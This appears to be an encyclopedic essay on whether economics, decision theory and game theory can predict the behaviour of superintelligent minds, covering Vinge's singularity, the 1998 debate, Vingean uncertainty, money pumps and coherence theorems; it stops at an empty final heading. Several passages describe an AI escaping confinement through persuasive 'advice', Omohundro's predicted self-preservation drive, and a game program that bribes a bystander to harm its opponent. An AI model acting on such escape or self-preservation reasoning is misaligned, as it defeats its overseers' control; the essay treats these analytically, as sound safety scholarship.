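# Predicting the motives and social outcomes of superintelligent minds from economics and game theory

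## Can anything be known in advance about minds far more capable than ours?

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field of thought. It could be a computer program, a heavily modified human, or a network of people and machines that thinks as one. For decades philosophers, economists and computer scientists have tried to work out what such minds would want, whether power would concentrate in one of them or stay spread among many, and how they would treat each other and anyone weaker. Most of the tools come from economics and game theory, which scholars developed to study human buyers, firms and armies. But much of the theory assumes only that an agent has goals and cannot have everything at once, so it might also apply to minds quite unlike ours.

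Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, made the first sustained argument on this question. He doubted that much of what we know about existing minds would apply to far more capable ones.

### Vinge's wall

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the Singularity, a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His famous image of an opaque wall across the future first described a problem in his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to extrapolate technology carefully, and Vinge reported that their most diligent extrapolations now soon ended in something they could not know. In a 1995 Wired interview,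 excerpted by Elon University, he made the claim more generally, saying that beyond the Singularity things are "completely unknowable".

Vinge liked to use a pair of thought experiments to explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from earlier inventions. If Mark Twain came to the present by time machine, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but you could never explain it to a goldfish. Earlier inventions surprised people, who could then catch up as Twain would. Vinge expected people to be as unable to understand a world with superhuman intelligence as a goldfish is to understand ours.

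Vinge's 1993 essay distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running faster. "Strong superhumanity" is better in kind, and Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand dog years would probably still not produce one human insight. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence pictured only the weak kind.

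Yet the essay also makes confident predictions about superhuman minds. Vinge argued that nobody could keep one locked up, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He argued that strict built-in rules would not last either, because they would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. Both arguments rest on incentives and relative ability. A possible defence of Vinge is that these predictions concern the arrival of such minds, before the point at which he thought prediction fails, but much of what people most want to know also concerns that period.

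### The replies of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought that people constantly talked about Vinge's idea but rarely examined it, so for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week debate followed in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Eight of the comments were later reprinted under the same title in a book (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

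Hanson's own comment rejected the goldfish comparison. It works only if minds stand on a single ladder and each can understand nothing of those well above it, and Hanson denied that such a ladder exists. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and narrow ones, which cannot. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans are already general systems. Whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another then depends on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general. Hanson pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious attention. He also noted that groups already understand things, and manage systems, that no single member could. He granted that new kinds of mind would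 make the future harder to foresee, but he saw no absolute barrier to foreseeing it.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, reached a similar view from computer science. Humans seem able to act as universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program given enough time and memory. If so, a superior mind would differ from ours in capacity rather than in kind, as a large computer differs from a small one.

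These arguments show only that people can probably understand what sort of thing a superintelligence is, and some of the constraints on it, without being able to follow its thoughts. The condition "given enough time and memory" matters because human predictors lack enough of both. An idea that somebody could explain to us is also of little use until somebody does, and the only mind able to explain it may not want to.

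The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the word "singularity" combined three claims: Verticality (change becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (minds far beyond ours come to exist) and Unpredictability (we cannot know what follows). One can accept the first two and reject the third, as Bostrom was inclined to do. He stressed that the third is a strong claim, since it means that we cannot know anything about the world after superintelligence, not just that we know little now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make things go well, because nobody could tell which actions would lead to which results.

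Bostrom suggested, for example, that a superintelligence would probably send out a wave of space colonisation in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economic rationality should also make some of their behaviour predictable. He distinguished predicting what such minds would do from understanding what their lives would be like. We might have no idea how some engineered state of bliss would feel and still predict that a mind which wanted it would gather the materials to produce it.

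In an email exchange of July 1998, a correspondent named Dan C. told Hanson that nobody could assign a probability to any action a superintelligence might take, unless physics ruled the action out. Hanson answered that Dan probably could not think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could. Dan reasonably replied that for black holes he could look up the literature or ask an expert. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the September debate, used a weaker standard. He wrote that calling the future predictable only means that we do not give every possible future the same probability. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but everyone had grounds to think it very likely. By that standard, we can already use physics to predict something about any mind, for instance that it will very probably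 never signal faster than light. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, given how badly people forecast them in their own societies.

The programmer Hal Finney accepted the comparison between people trying to understand superintelligences and lower animals trying to understand humans. Insects probably understand nothing, he wrote, but they have a working model of their surroundings, which include humans, and that model is often right about humans at its own level of detail. A butterfly flees from large animals, and some of the people it meets would catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long prospered around humans. People might likewise draw a few simple, correct conclusions about superintelligences while missing nearly all of their mental life. Finney thought Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution could be of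 this kind.

Finney's argument has a gap, though. Lice and cockroaches adapted to humans over many generations, and nobody has a comparable history of living with superintelligences. The butterfly supports his argument better, because its rule is general enough to work for an animal it has never encountered. But a crude model can be accurate and still omit the danger that matters most. The butterfly's rule helps it escape a net, but not insecticide or the ploughing of its meadow.

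### What Vinge conceded and what he kept

Vinge noted that in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, whereas these commentators mostly accepted that and disputed unknowability instead. He replied to Hanson's argument about abstraction that he had no "killer argument", only considerations that gave him an intuition the other way, and he admitted that several of these rested on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like. He also said that a more level-headed view, close to Hanson's, had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He could imagine a creature whose self-aware part was no deeper than a human being and whose advantage was extraordinarily good intuition, produced by a vast number of unconscious processes. People could imagine such a mind fairly well, since they already depend on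 mental work they never see. He agreed with Nielsen that even superhumans would be unable to achieve some clearly stated goals.

Vinge kept both a mild claim and a strong one. The mild claim is that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". None of the critics disputed this, though Hanson complained on the email list that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. The strong claim is that what follows is truly unknowable. Vinge continued to support it by intuition and repeated it for the rest of his life. Soon after retiring from teaching, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards was intrinsically unknowable from our side. In 2008 he told David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that he leaned more than most people towards the view that we can't see beyond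 the event. He also repeated his goldfish analogy, which he used again in a 2019 interview with Mark Pesce.

Vinge still saw reason to think about superhuman minds. If the change came slowly, he wrote in his reply, speculating about them would be a matter of life and death. *Technological Singularity* (2013) includes notes he added to the essay in 2003, which give rough durations for the change. In a "hard takeoff", control would pass to superhumans within a few hundred hours, leaving hardly any time to plan, while a "soft takeoff" would last decades or more than a century, so people could experiment and adjust along the way.

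After the debate, the strong claim was still supported only by an intuition. Its critics had shown that general knowledge about such minds was possible, but they had not produced any. To do so, they needed a theory whose conclusions do not depend on how intelligent the agent is.

### The vocabulary of goals and games

Decision theory and game theory are the obvious candidates for predicting how minds far more capable than ours would behave. Decision theory studies how an agent with goals should choose, and game theory extends it to several agents at once.

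A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. For a patient saving money for an operation, health is the final goal and money is the instrumental one. Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy* (1997) illustrates the difference with golf. Golfers presumably play because it is fun. If direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres gave them far more fun, with no ill effects, we would have no reason to expect them to insist on golf. *Scarcity* means that there is not enough of something to satisfy every want at once. For example, an hour of computing time spent on one problem can't be spent on another.

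A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A farmer might put a full harvest at 10, a half harvest at 6 and a failed one at 0. When results are uncertain, the *expected utility* of an action $a$ is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome $o$:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

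Suppose a farmer can plant a hardy crop, which always gives half a harvest, or a delicate one, which gives a full harvest half the time and otherwise fails. The farmer values a full harvest at 10, half a harvest at 6 and a failure at 0. Each crop's score is the average of these values, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so the hardy crop scores 6 and the delicate one 5. An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent that always picks the option with the highest score, so a farmer of this kind plants the hardy crop. If the delicate crop's chance of success rises to 70 per cent, it scores 7 and the farmer switches.

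A *game* is any situation in which the result for each agent depends on what the others choose. Say that two farmers draw water from the same well, and each can pump gently or hard. These are their utilities:

| | Second farmer pumps gently | Second farmer pumps hard |
|---|---|---|
| First farmer pumps gently | 3 for each | 1 for the first, 4 for the second |
| First farmer pumps hard | 4 for the first, 1 for the second | 2 for each |

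An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The farmers are in equilibrium when both pump hard, because one who eases off alone drops from 2 to 1. If both pumped gently, either could go from 3 to 4 by pumping hard, so that is not an equilibrium. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A joint switch from hard to gentle pumping would be one, since each farmer would rise from 2 to 3, but neither can bring it about alone.

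The table does not include the farmers' intelligence. Two superintelligences with the same utilities, choosing independently and with no way to bind or inspect each other, would face the same problem. They might be very good at changing the problem, with meters, contracts or some way of reading each other's intentions, and then the table would no longer describe their situation.

### Conditional predictions and forecasts

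Most claims about superintelligent minds are conditional predictions, including many that people state as forecasts. An example of a conditional prediction is "If two agents share a well, have certain utilities and cannot hold each other to an agreement, both will pump hard." This can be sound even if no such well ever exists. To forecast what will happen, you also need grounds for thinking that the "if" part will come true.

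Bostrom proposed a method of replacing "you should do X" with conditional statements such as "if you want A, the most efficient action is X; if you want B, it is Y". These statements are purely factual, so we can check them without first settling which values are right. He also placed the burden of proof on anyone who holds that we can know nothing at all about superintelligence, since that is a philosophical claim and needs an argument like any other.

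Bostrom considered an "autopotent" system, which has complete knowledge of itself and complete power to change itself. Suppose its builders want it to solve a physics problem and promise it pleasure as a reward. If pleasure is its final goal, solving the problem is only a means to that goal. The system will drop the physics, because it can rewire itself to feel pleasure directly, as intensely and for as long as it likes. If its final goal is instead to solve the problem, it will keep working, because making itself feel pleased or falsely believe it had succeeded would not solve the problem. Bostrom concluded that no stable autopotent agent could be a selfish pleasure-seeker, though he called these arguments naive, oversimplified and very preliminary. The reasoning requires no information about alien psychology, but it assumes that the system has full control over itself, has a single clear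 final goal, and is confident that its supervisors will not interfere. If any of these assumptions is weakened, the conclusion may not hold.

In the 1998 debate, Bostrom forecast a colonisation wave. His remark about economic rationality was conditional on there being several competing agents, and he added in the same sentence that he suspected there might not be. A reader who is 90 per cent confident in that inference and gives even odds to there being several agents would put the probability of the result coming about in that way at only 45 per cent, and each further uncertain assumption would lower it.

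Two other participants disagreed about the "if" part. Damien Broderick, a novelist and critic, guessed that perhaps none of the lessons of human history would apply after superintelligence, with the possible exceptions of game theory and physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading writer on the dangers of AI, would not exempt even game theory. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one distinguishable agent. He was questioning the premises of game theory rather than its mathematics. With unlimited resources, the farmers would have nothing to fight over, and if they merged into one agent, there would be no game between them to analyze.

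## How can an outcome be predicted when the actions cannot?

People often predict where a process will end when they can't predict its steps. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, nobody can list in advance when it will switch the heating on and off, because that depends on the weather, open doors and the number of people in the room. But anyone can predict that the room will stay near 20°C, because the thermostat responds to whatever changes the temperature. An agent with a goal responds to changes in a similar way, but with a much wider range of actions. The usual example is chess, where the goal and the players' relative skill are both easy to state.

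### Predicting a stronger player

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of its moves could play at least as well by making the move it would make in the same position. So weaker players, including its own programmers, couldn't predict all of its moves. Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose pages on AI come largely from Yudkowsky, gives the general rule in *Vinge's Principle*. In domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

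The programmers still knew that Deep Blue would play to win. As they improved it, they became less sure of its next move and more sure that it would win. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what its actions will achieve.

Information theory lets us put numbers on this. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among $n$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 n$ bits. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves at every turn, as White does at the start of a game, and you have no idea which it will choose. Each move carries $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits, so 40 moves carry about 173 bits, which corresponds to roughly $10^{52}$ possible sequences. If you give Deep Blue a 99.9 per cent chance of beating you, the result carries almost no uncertainty:

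$$H = -0.999\log_2 0.999 - 0.001\log_2 0.001 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

A good player would guess the moves better, but even someone who could narrow each move to four equally likely candidates would have 80 bits of uncertainty over the game.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Random moves are also hard to predict, so something other than unpredictability must make Deep Blue's victory predictable. To isolate it, Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. At each turn, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

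In a simpler case, a position offers two moves, one winning and one losing, and you can't tell which is which. You give each move a 50 per cent chance of being played. A player who can tell them apart will certainly win, while one who tosses a coin will win half the time. If the game has ten such positions in a row and a single mistake loses it, the skilled player will still certainly win, but the coin-tosser will win only about once in a thousand games. You can predict the skilled player's win without predicting the moves because that player's choices depend on which move is good.

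The rules of chess determine which move is good, so you are uncertain only because your ability to calculate is limited. An observer with *logical omniscience*, who knew every consequence of what they already knew, would see the winning move. Arbital attributes the whole contrast between the two programs to the observer's lack of logical omniscience.

It also explains why a surprising move should worry you if Deep Blue plays it but not if RandomBlue does. Suppose you score moves out of 100 by how much they help the player who makes them, and you give the obvious move 70 and a strange rook move 40. If Deep Blue plays the rook move, it has calculated that this is better than the obvious move, and it judges positions better than you do. You might have overrated the obvious move, but the rook move also had to beat all the others, so usually the better explanation is that you missed a strength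 in it. You should therefore probably rate it above 70 and expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the same move, you have no reason to change your score of 40, and you can expect to win sooner.

### What the prediction depends on

You can predict that Deep Blue will win if you know its goal, if it is better at chess than its opponent, and if you know roughly what it can do. Each condition weakens the prediction in a different way when it fails.

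Suppose Deep Blue had a teaching mode that let beginners win, and you thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it was on. Your confidence that Deep Blue would win would fall to about 90 per cent, and the uncertainty of the result would rise from 0.011 bits to about 0.47 bits. A stronger program would not restore your confidence, because it would also be better at losing on purpose. If an agent could have any of eight equally likely goals, each leading to a different result, the uncertainty would be three bits however capable the agent was.

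An agent's skill helps predict the outcome only when compared with the obstacles it faces. If Deep Blue plays an equally strong program, you know that both are trying to win, but you can't predict which will. An agent can also be unpredictable without being skilled. Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that an AI might search among options that people find hard to think about and still be less competent than they are, so its surprising moves might be bad ones. Before you treat surprise as a sign of a good plan, you need separate evidence of skill, such as a record of games won.

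In very simple domains, extra intelligence makes no difference. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them.

The agent's options are the hardest of these conditions to check. Yudkowsky called an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so cannot say exactly what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A beginner can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't knock the board over. A *rich domain* has too many possibilities for anyone to search them all, and the real world is far richer than any game. Every game also takes place inside the real world, so a proof that perfect play leads to a draw can miss options outside the rules. Yudkowsky imagined a tic-tac-toe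 program that used its own transistors as a radio, got onto the internet and offered a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player.

He used the term *strong* uncontainability for cases in which the agent uses facts we don't know in strategies we wouldn't recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood running river water over its surfaces, but would not have seen why a sketch of an air conditioner was a solution. They might still have predicted, correctly, that a visitor from our century would manage to cool the house, but they could not have predicted side effects such as the damage that some refrigerants did to the ozone layer.

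In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) quoted Arbital's arguments on both sides of whether a superintelligence would have many options that we can't list. We know chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. But human psychology is complicated and partly unknown, and past discoveries about how to exploit it often came as a surprise. People in the tenth century could not have listed the options of people in the twentieth, even though both were human. These arguments suggest that we can bound what an agent might do to lead much more tightly than what it might persuade people to do.

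### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person can then make the same decisions, and so is as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person, so he concluded that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even if they know its final goals.

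Even if we accept each step, the proof only rules out a person predicting every decision. A person could still predict many of them, just as anyone can predict a chess player who has only one legal move. The step from predicting decisions to being equally smart is also open to doubt. A reader commented on Arbital's page about Vinge's principle that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand to get its exact moves. The reader admitted that this would take an infeasible amount of time, and Arbital's version of the principle covers only people working without machine aid. With machine aid, people who had a copy of a program and knew its exact inputs in advance could run the copy first and read off the answer without becoming any smarter. They would rarely know the inputs to a superintelligence acting in the world, and running the copy might itself be dangerous, but neither obstacle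 makes prediction logically impossible.

Yampolskiy agreed that people can often predict results, which the proof does not concern. He noted that Deep Blue's developers did not know its moves in advance but did know that it would try to win. He allowed that statistical predictions could do better than chance. He also cited work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The only way to learn the exact future of some automata is to run them step by step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some such systems by ignoring small-scale detail.

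Yampolskiy proposed a rule of thumb that cannot hold for chess, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the agent. With 20 legal moves, your uncertainty about your opponent's next move can't exceed 4.3 bits, however strong the opponent is. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, can reach that limit with no intelligence.

Yampolskiy also concluded that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI an impossibility". His proof was about actions, so this conclusion required a further claim that most of the infinitely many paths to any desirable state are unsafe. If this is true, predicting the result is not enough to show that a system is safe. You might be certain that it will cure a disease without knowing what it will do to patients along the way. But Yampolskiy did not prove this claim, and a capable agent does not choose its path at random.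 If its goal includes not harming the patients, it will look for a safe path, even if such paths are rare.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument about human history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against thinkers, such as Marx, who claimed to have found laws of historical development. As McDonough (2021) summarizes the argument in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and we cannot predict that growth by rational or scientific methods, so we cannot predict the course of history. Popper thought the growth of knowledge was unpredictable because "we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow". Predicting a discovery in full would mean making it now, just as predicting Deep Blue's move would mean finding it yourself. If a superintelligence made most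 of the discoveries that shaped history, Popper's argument would seem to apply even more strongly.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* raises the objection that Popper's middle step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has it now, but that leaves open how much of it there will be. The article also mentions a milder reply, that people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set.

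Popper also had a more formal version of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises it as the claim that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. The biologist John Maynard Smith found this reasonable in his London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*. But the claim limits only what a predictor can know about itself. A chess teacher, for example, can often foresee what a pupil will work out next week. This exception gives people little help with a superintelligence, because they would be in the pupil's position, but the superintelligence could not foresee all of its own discoveries either.

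It would therefore face Vingean uncertainty whenever it improved itself or built a smarter successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the resulting problem, *Vingean reflection*, as how an agent can trust its future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that self will do. Standard decision theory handles this poorly because it assumes logical omniscience. In the existing models, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent. Agents that trust their future selves without a reason may put off a task for ever, each time trusting a later self to do it. So far, researchers have positive results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

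Predictions of results can also fail because of new knowledge. McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would run out of food and starve. Malthus did not try to predict any discoveries, but later ones in farming and land management proved him wrong. Unlike the chess prediction, his was that people would fail to get something they badly wanted. New ideas make such failures less likely because they help capable agents reach their goals. So it is safer to predict that a superintelligence will find a way to win than that it will never get past a particular obstacle, unless the obstacle is a law of physics.

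### From the chessboard to the world

Popper accepted that economists could predict what would happen under specified conditions. But he argued that unconditional long-range forecasts work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is very nearly such a system. Chess comes close too, since its rules stay the same, nothing off the board normally affects the game, and people can learn from thousands of earlier games. The arrival of a superintelligence would be a new event in a world that was already changing.

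In chess the rules also define what counts as winning, and Deep Blue's programmers built that goal into it. In most real cases, as Yampolskiy noted, people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". If we have no idea what an agent wants, we can predict very little about the world it would produce, even if we are confident that it will succeed, although we might still guess some of the means it would use.

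We can try to infer an agent's goal from what it has already done. Arbital suggests looking for a compact description of what the agent's past actions achieved, treating that as its goal, and predicting that its future actions will achieve the same thing. If a chess program has beaten nearly everyone it has played, we can infer that it is trying to win and expect it to beat its next opponent. But several goals can fit the same record. A delivery robot that always drives around a fenced field might be avoiding damage to the crops, or it might be unable to get through the fence. It would behave the same way in both cases until somebody took the fence down.

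*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically for an observer who can see only an AI's behaviour and its consequences. Many internal models of the world may fit what the observer has seen, and they may lead to different decisions in a new environment. The paper calls the AI *weakly predictable* there if every model that fits rules out at least one particular decision, and *strongly predictable* if only one decision remains. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decision it rules out is the dangerous one. But even years of watching the robot drive around the fence would not rule out its driving across the crops once the fence was gone.

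## Would such a mind act like the rational agent of economic theory?

Many writers have argued that any sufficiently advanced agent would act as an expected utility maximiser, whatever it wanted. If they are right, we can know what form a superintelligence's choices would take without knowing what it wants. Their argument starts from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

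### The expected utility theorem

The theorem is about *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one entry. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally.
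- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms.

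The farmer from earlier shows where the utility numbers come from. We can assign a full harvest a utility of 10 and a failure a utility of 0. By continuity, the farmer finds some gamble between the two exactly as good as a guaranteed half harvest. If that gamble gives a 60 per cent chance of a full harvest, half a harvest must have a utility of 6. Independence then lets us replace half a harvest with this gamble wherever it appears in a lottery. Every lottery reduces to a single overall chance of a full harvest, and the farmer prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance.

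The farmer doesn't need to calculate anything for this to hold, because the theorem only concerns the pattern of choices. The theorem also places no limit on what the agent wants. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) stresses that an agent could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and terrible values.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent which breaks them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which breaks transitivity. It owns A, and it will pay a cent to swap any item for one it prefers. A trader offers to swap its A for C, then its C for B, then its B for A. The agent accepts each offer and ends with the item it started with, three cents poorer. The trader can then start again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

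A similar pump works against some agents that break independence. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, but prefers a ticket that gives coffee on heads and water on tails to a ticket that gives tea on heads and water on tails. It starts with the tea ticket and pays a cent to swap it for the coffee ticket. If the coin lands heads, it pays another cent to swap the coffee for tea, so it has paid two cents for tea. If the coin lands tails, it has paid one cent for water. In either case, it would have had the same drink for free by keeping its first ticket.

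Inconsistent beliefs can be exploited too. Andrews describes a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that your stated probabilities follow the rules of probability if and only if nobody can build a set of bets that guarantees you a loss. If you think there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 50 per cent chance of no rain, you will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost you $1.10 and pay exactly one dollar, whether or not it rains.

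Simple money pumps only work on agents that don't look ahead. If the agent with circular preferences knew that all three offers were coming, it could reason that accepting B would lead it to accept A, which it had at the start. It would therefore pay one cent for C, which it prefers to A, and stop there. Philosophers have built more elaborate pumps to exploit agents with foresight, but these need further assumptions about how such agents plan.

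### Omohundro's inference

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used these arguments to make a prediction about AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that such systems would clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. He also derived a list of drives that he expected them to have, such as self-preservation.

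The argument is that resources are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that loses money through circular preferences has a reason to correct them. People can't rewrite their own brains, but an AI that could inspect and edit its own code could remove such flaws until none were left to exploit. According to the argument, it would then satisfy the axioms and act as an expected utility maximiser.

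The philosopher Adam Bales disputed nearly every part of this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). According to Riley Harris's summary for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Bales rejected the claims that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it. The last claim matters most for forecasting, because without it even a proof that superintelligences maximise expected utility would be very little help in predicting what they do.

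### Any behaviour maximises something

A robot that twitches at random for an hour perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact history of twitches and 0 to every other history. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this kind of construction to argue that calling a system an expected utility maximiser does not imply that it pursues goals in any ordinary sense. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview from the research group AI Impacts, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

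We can defend the victim of the money pump with the same construction. Perhaps it enjoys trading, or wants a history in which it holds A, then C, then B, then A again. If so, its three cents bought what it wanted. We called the three cents a loss because we assumed that the agent cared only about what it ended up with, not how it got there. Under that assumption, the argument does count against circular trading, because an agent that cares only about its final holdings has no good reason to pay to end up where it started. But the assumption is about what the agent wants, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

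Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, thought Shah's argument was technically sound but missed an important connection between obeying the axioms and pursuing goals. A natural candidate for that connection is the shortness of the utility function. To describe the twitching robot as a maximiser, you have to write every twitch into its utility function, and you can't use the result to predict what the robot will do in the next hour. "Winning at chess", the kind of compact description that Arbital looked for, covers thousands of Deep Blue's moves and also predicts its next game. So a useful version of Omohundro's prediction would be that a *short* utility function will describe a superintelligence well. The money pump argument doesn't establish this, because an agent with a very complicated utility function is just as safe from money pumps.

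Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the weaker claim that the arguments show a pressure towards pursuing goals, even if they don't guarantee the result. For example, a household robot might spend the morning stacking boxes and the afternoon unstacking them because two of its goals conflict. This wastes effort by the robot's own standards, and any repair will leave it working more steadily towards something. The pressure wouldn't affect the twitching robot, which has no goals to frustrate. But developers usually train AI systems to complete tasks, so the systems people use are more likely to start with something like goals.

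### Preferences with gaps

Even an agent that cares only about outcomes might avoid money pumps without satisfying all four axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued this in *There are no coherence theorems*. Writers on AI safety often claimed that certain theorems prove that an agent must act as an expected utility maximiser or be liable to pursue a strategy when a better one, by its own preferences, was available. Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes the axioms and does not involve losses.

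His main target was completeness. Suppose an agent owns a painting and has no preference between it and a rare manuscript. It also has no preference between the manuscript and the painting with a scratch on it, though it prefers the clean painting to the scratched one. This differs from indifference, because an agent that valued the clean painting and the manuscript exactly equally would prefer the manuscript to the scratched painting. Many people have gaps like this in their preferences. Someone torn between two careers usually stays torn even if one of them offers an extra dollar a year.

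Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to leave it open to exploitation. It might swap the clean painting for the manuscript, then the manuscript for the scratched painting. Neither trade goes against its preferences, yet it ends up with something worse than it had at the start. Thornley's solution is that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Having turned down the clean painting, it refuses the scratched one and keeps the manuscript. It avoids ending up with something it considers worse than what it started with, but it still isn't an expected utility maximiser, because the manuscript's utility would have to equal that of both paintings, and the clean one has a higher utility than the scratched one. The philosopher Sami Petersen later formalised this kind of solution.

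Under this rule the agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that had started with the manuscript could accept the scratched painting, but this one must refuse it. It is not obviously foolish to refuse a damaged version of something you recently gave away in good condition, though some people see the difference as irrational because both agents now have the same options. A machine could easily keep the records the rule requires.

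Critics of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* objected to its title as well as its argument. Some said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result obviously is a coherence theorem, if that means a theorem connecting sensible-looking conditions to maximising expected utility. Thornley could accept that definition, but the argument requires theorems showing that agents who don't maximise expected utility will pursue losing strategies. The *complete class theorem* comes closer because it does concern losing strategies, but it rules out alternatives to maximising expected utility only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. One commenter replied that Thornley would need a more compelling case against completeness itself, which is the real point of disagreement.

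The best argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can miss good deals. Suppose an agent values paintings and manuscripts but has no rate of exchange between them, and keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference. It declines an offer of ten manuscripts for one painting, then declines an offer of ten paintings for one manuscript. If it had accepted both, it would have gained nine of each. An agent with an exchange rate would have accepted at least one. An agent with gaps can also avoid the mistake by comparing whole plans instead of single trades, but only if it can foresee the second offer. So a powerful agent has a reason to close many of its gaps, though not necessarily all.

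### When a flaw is worth keeping

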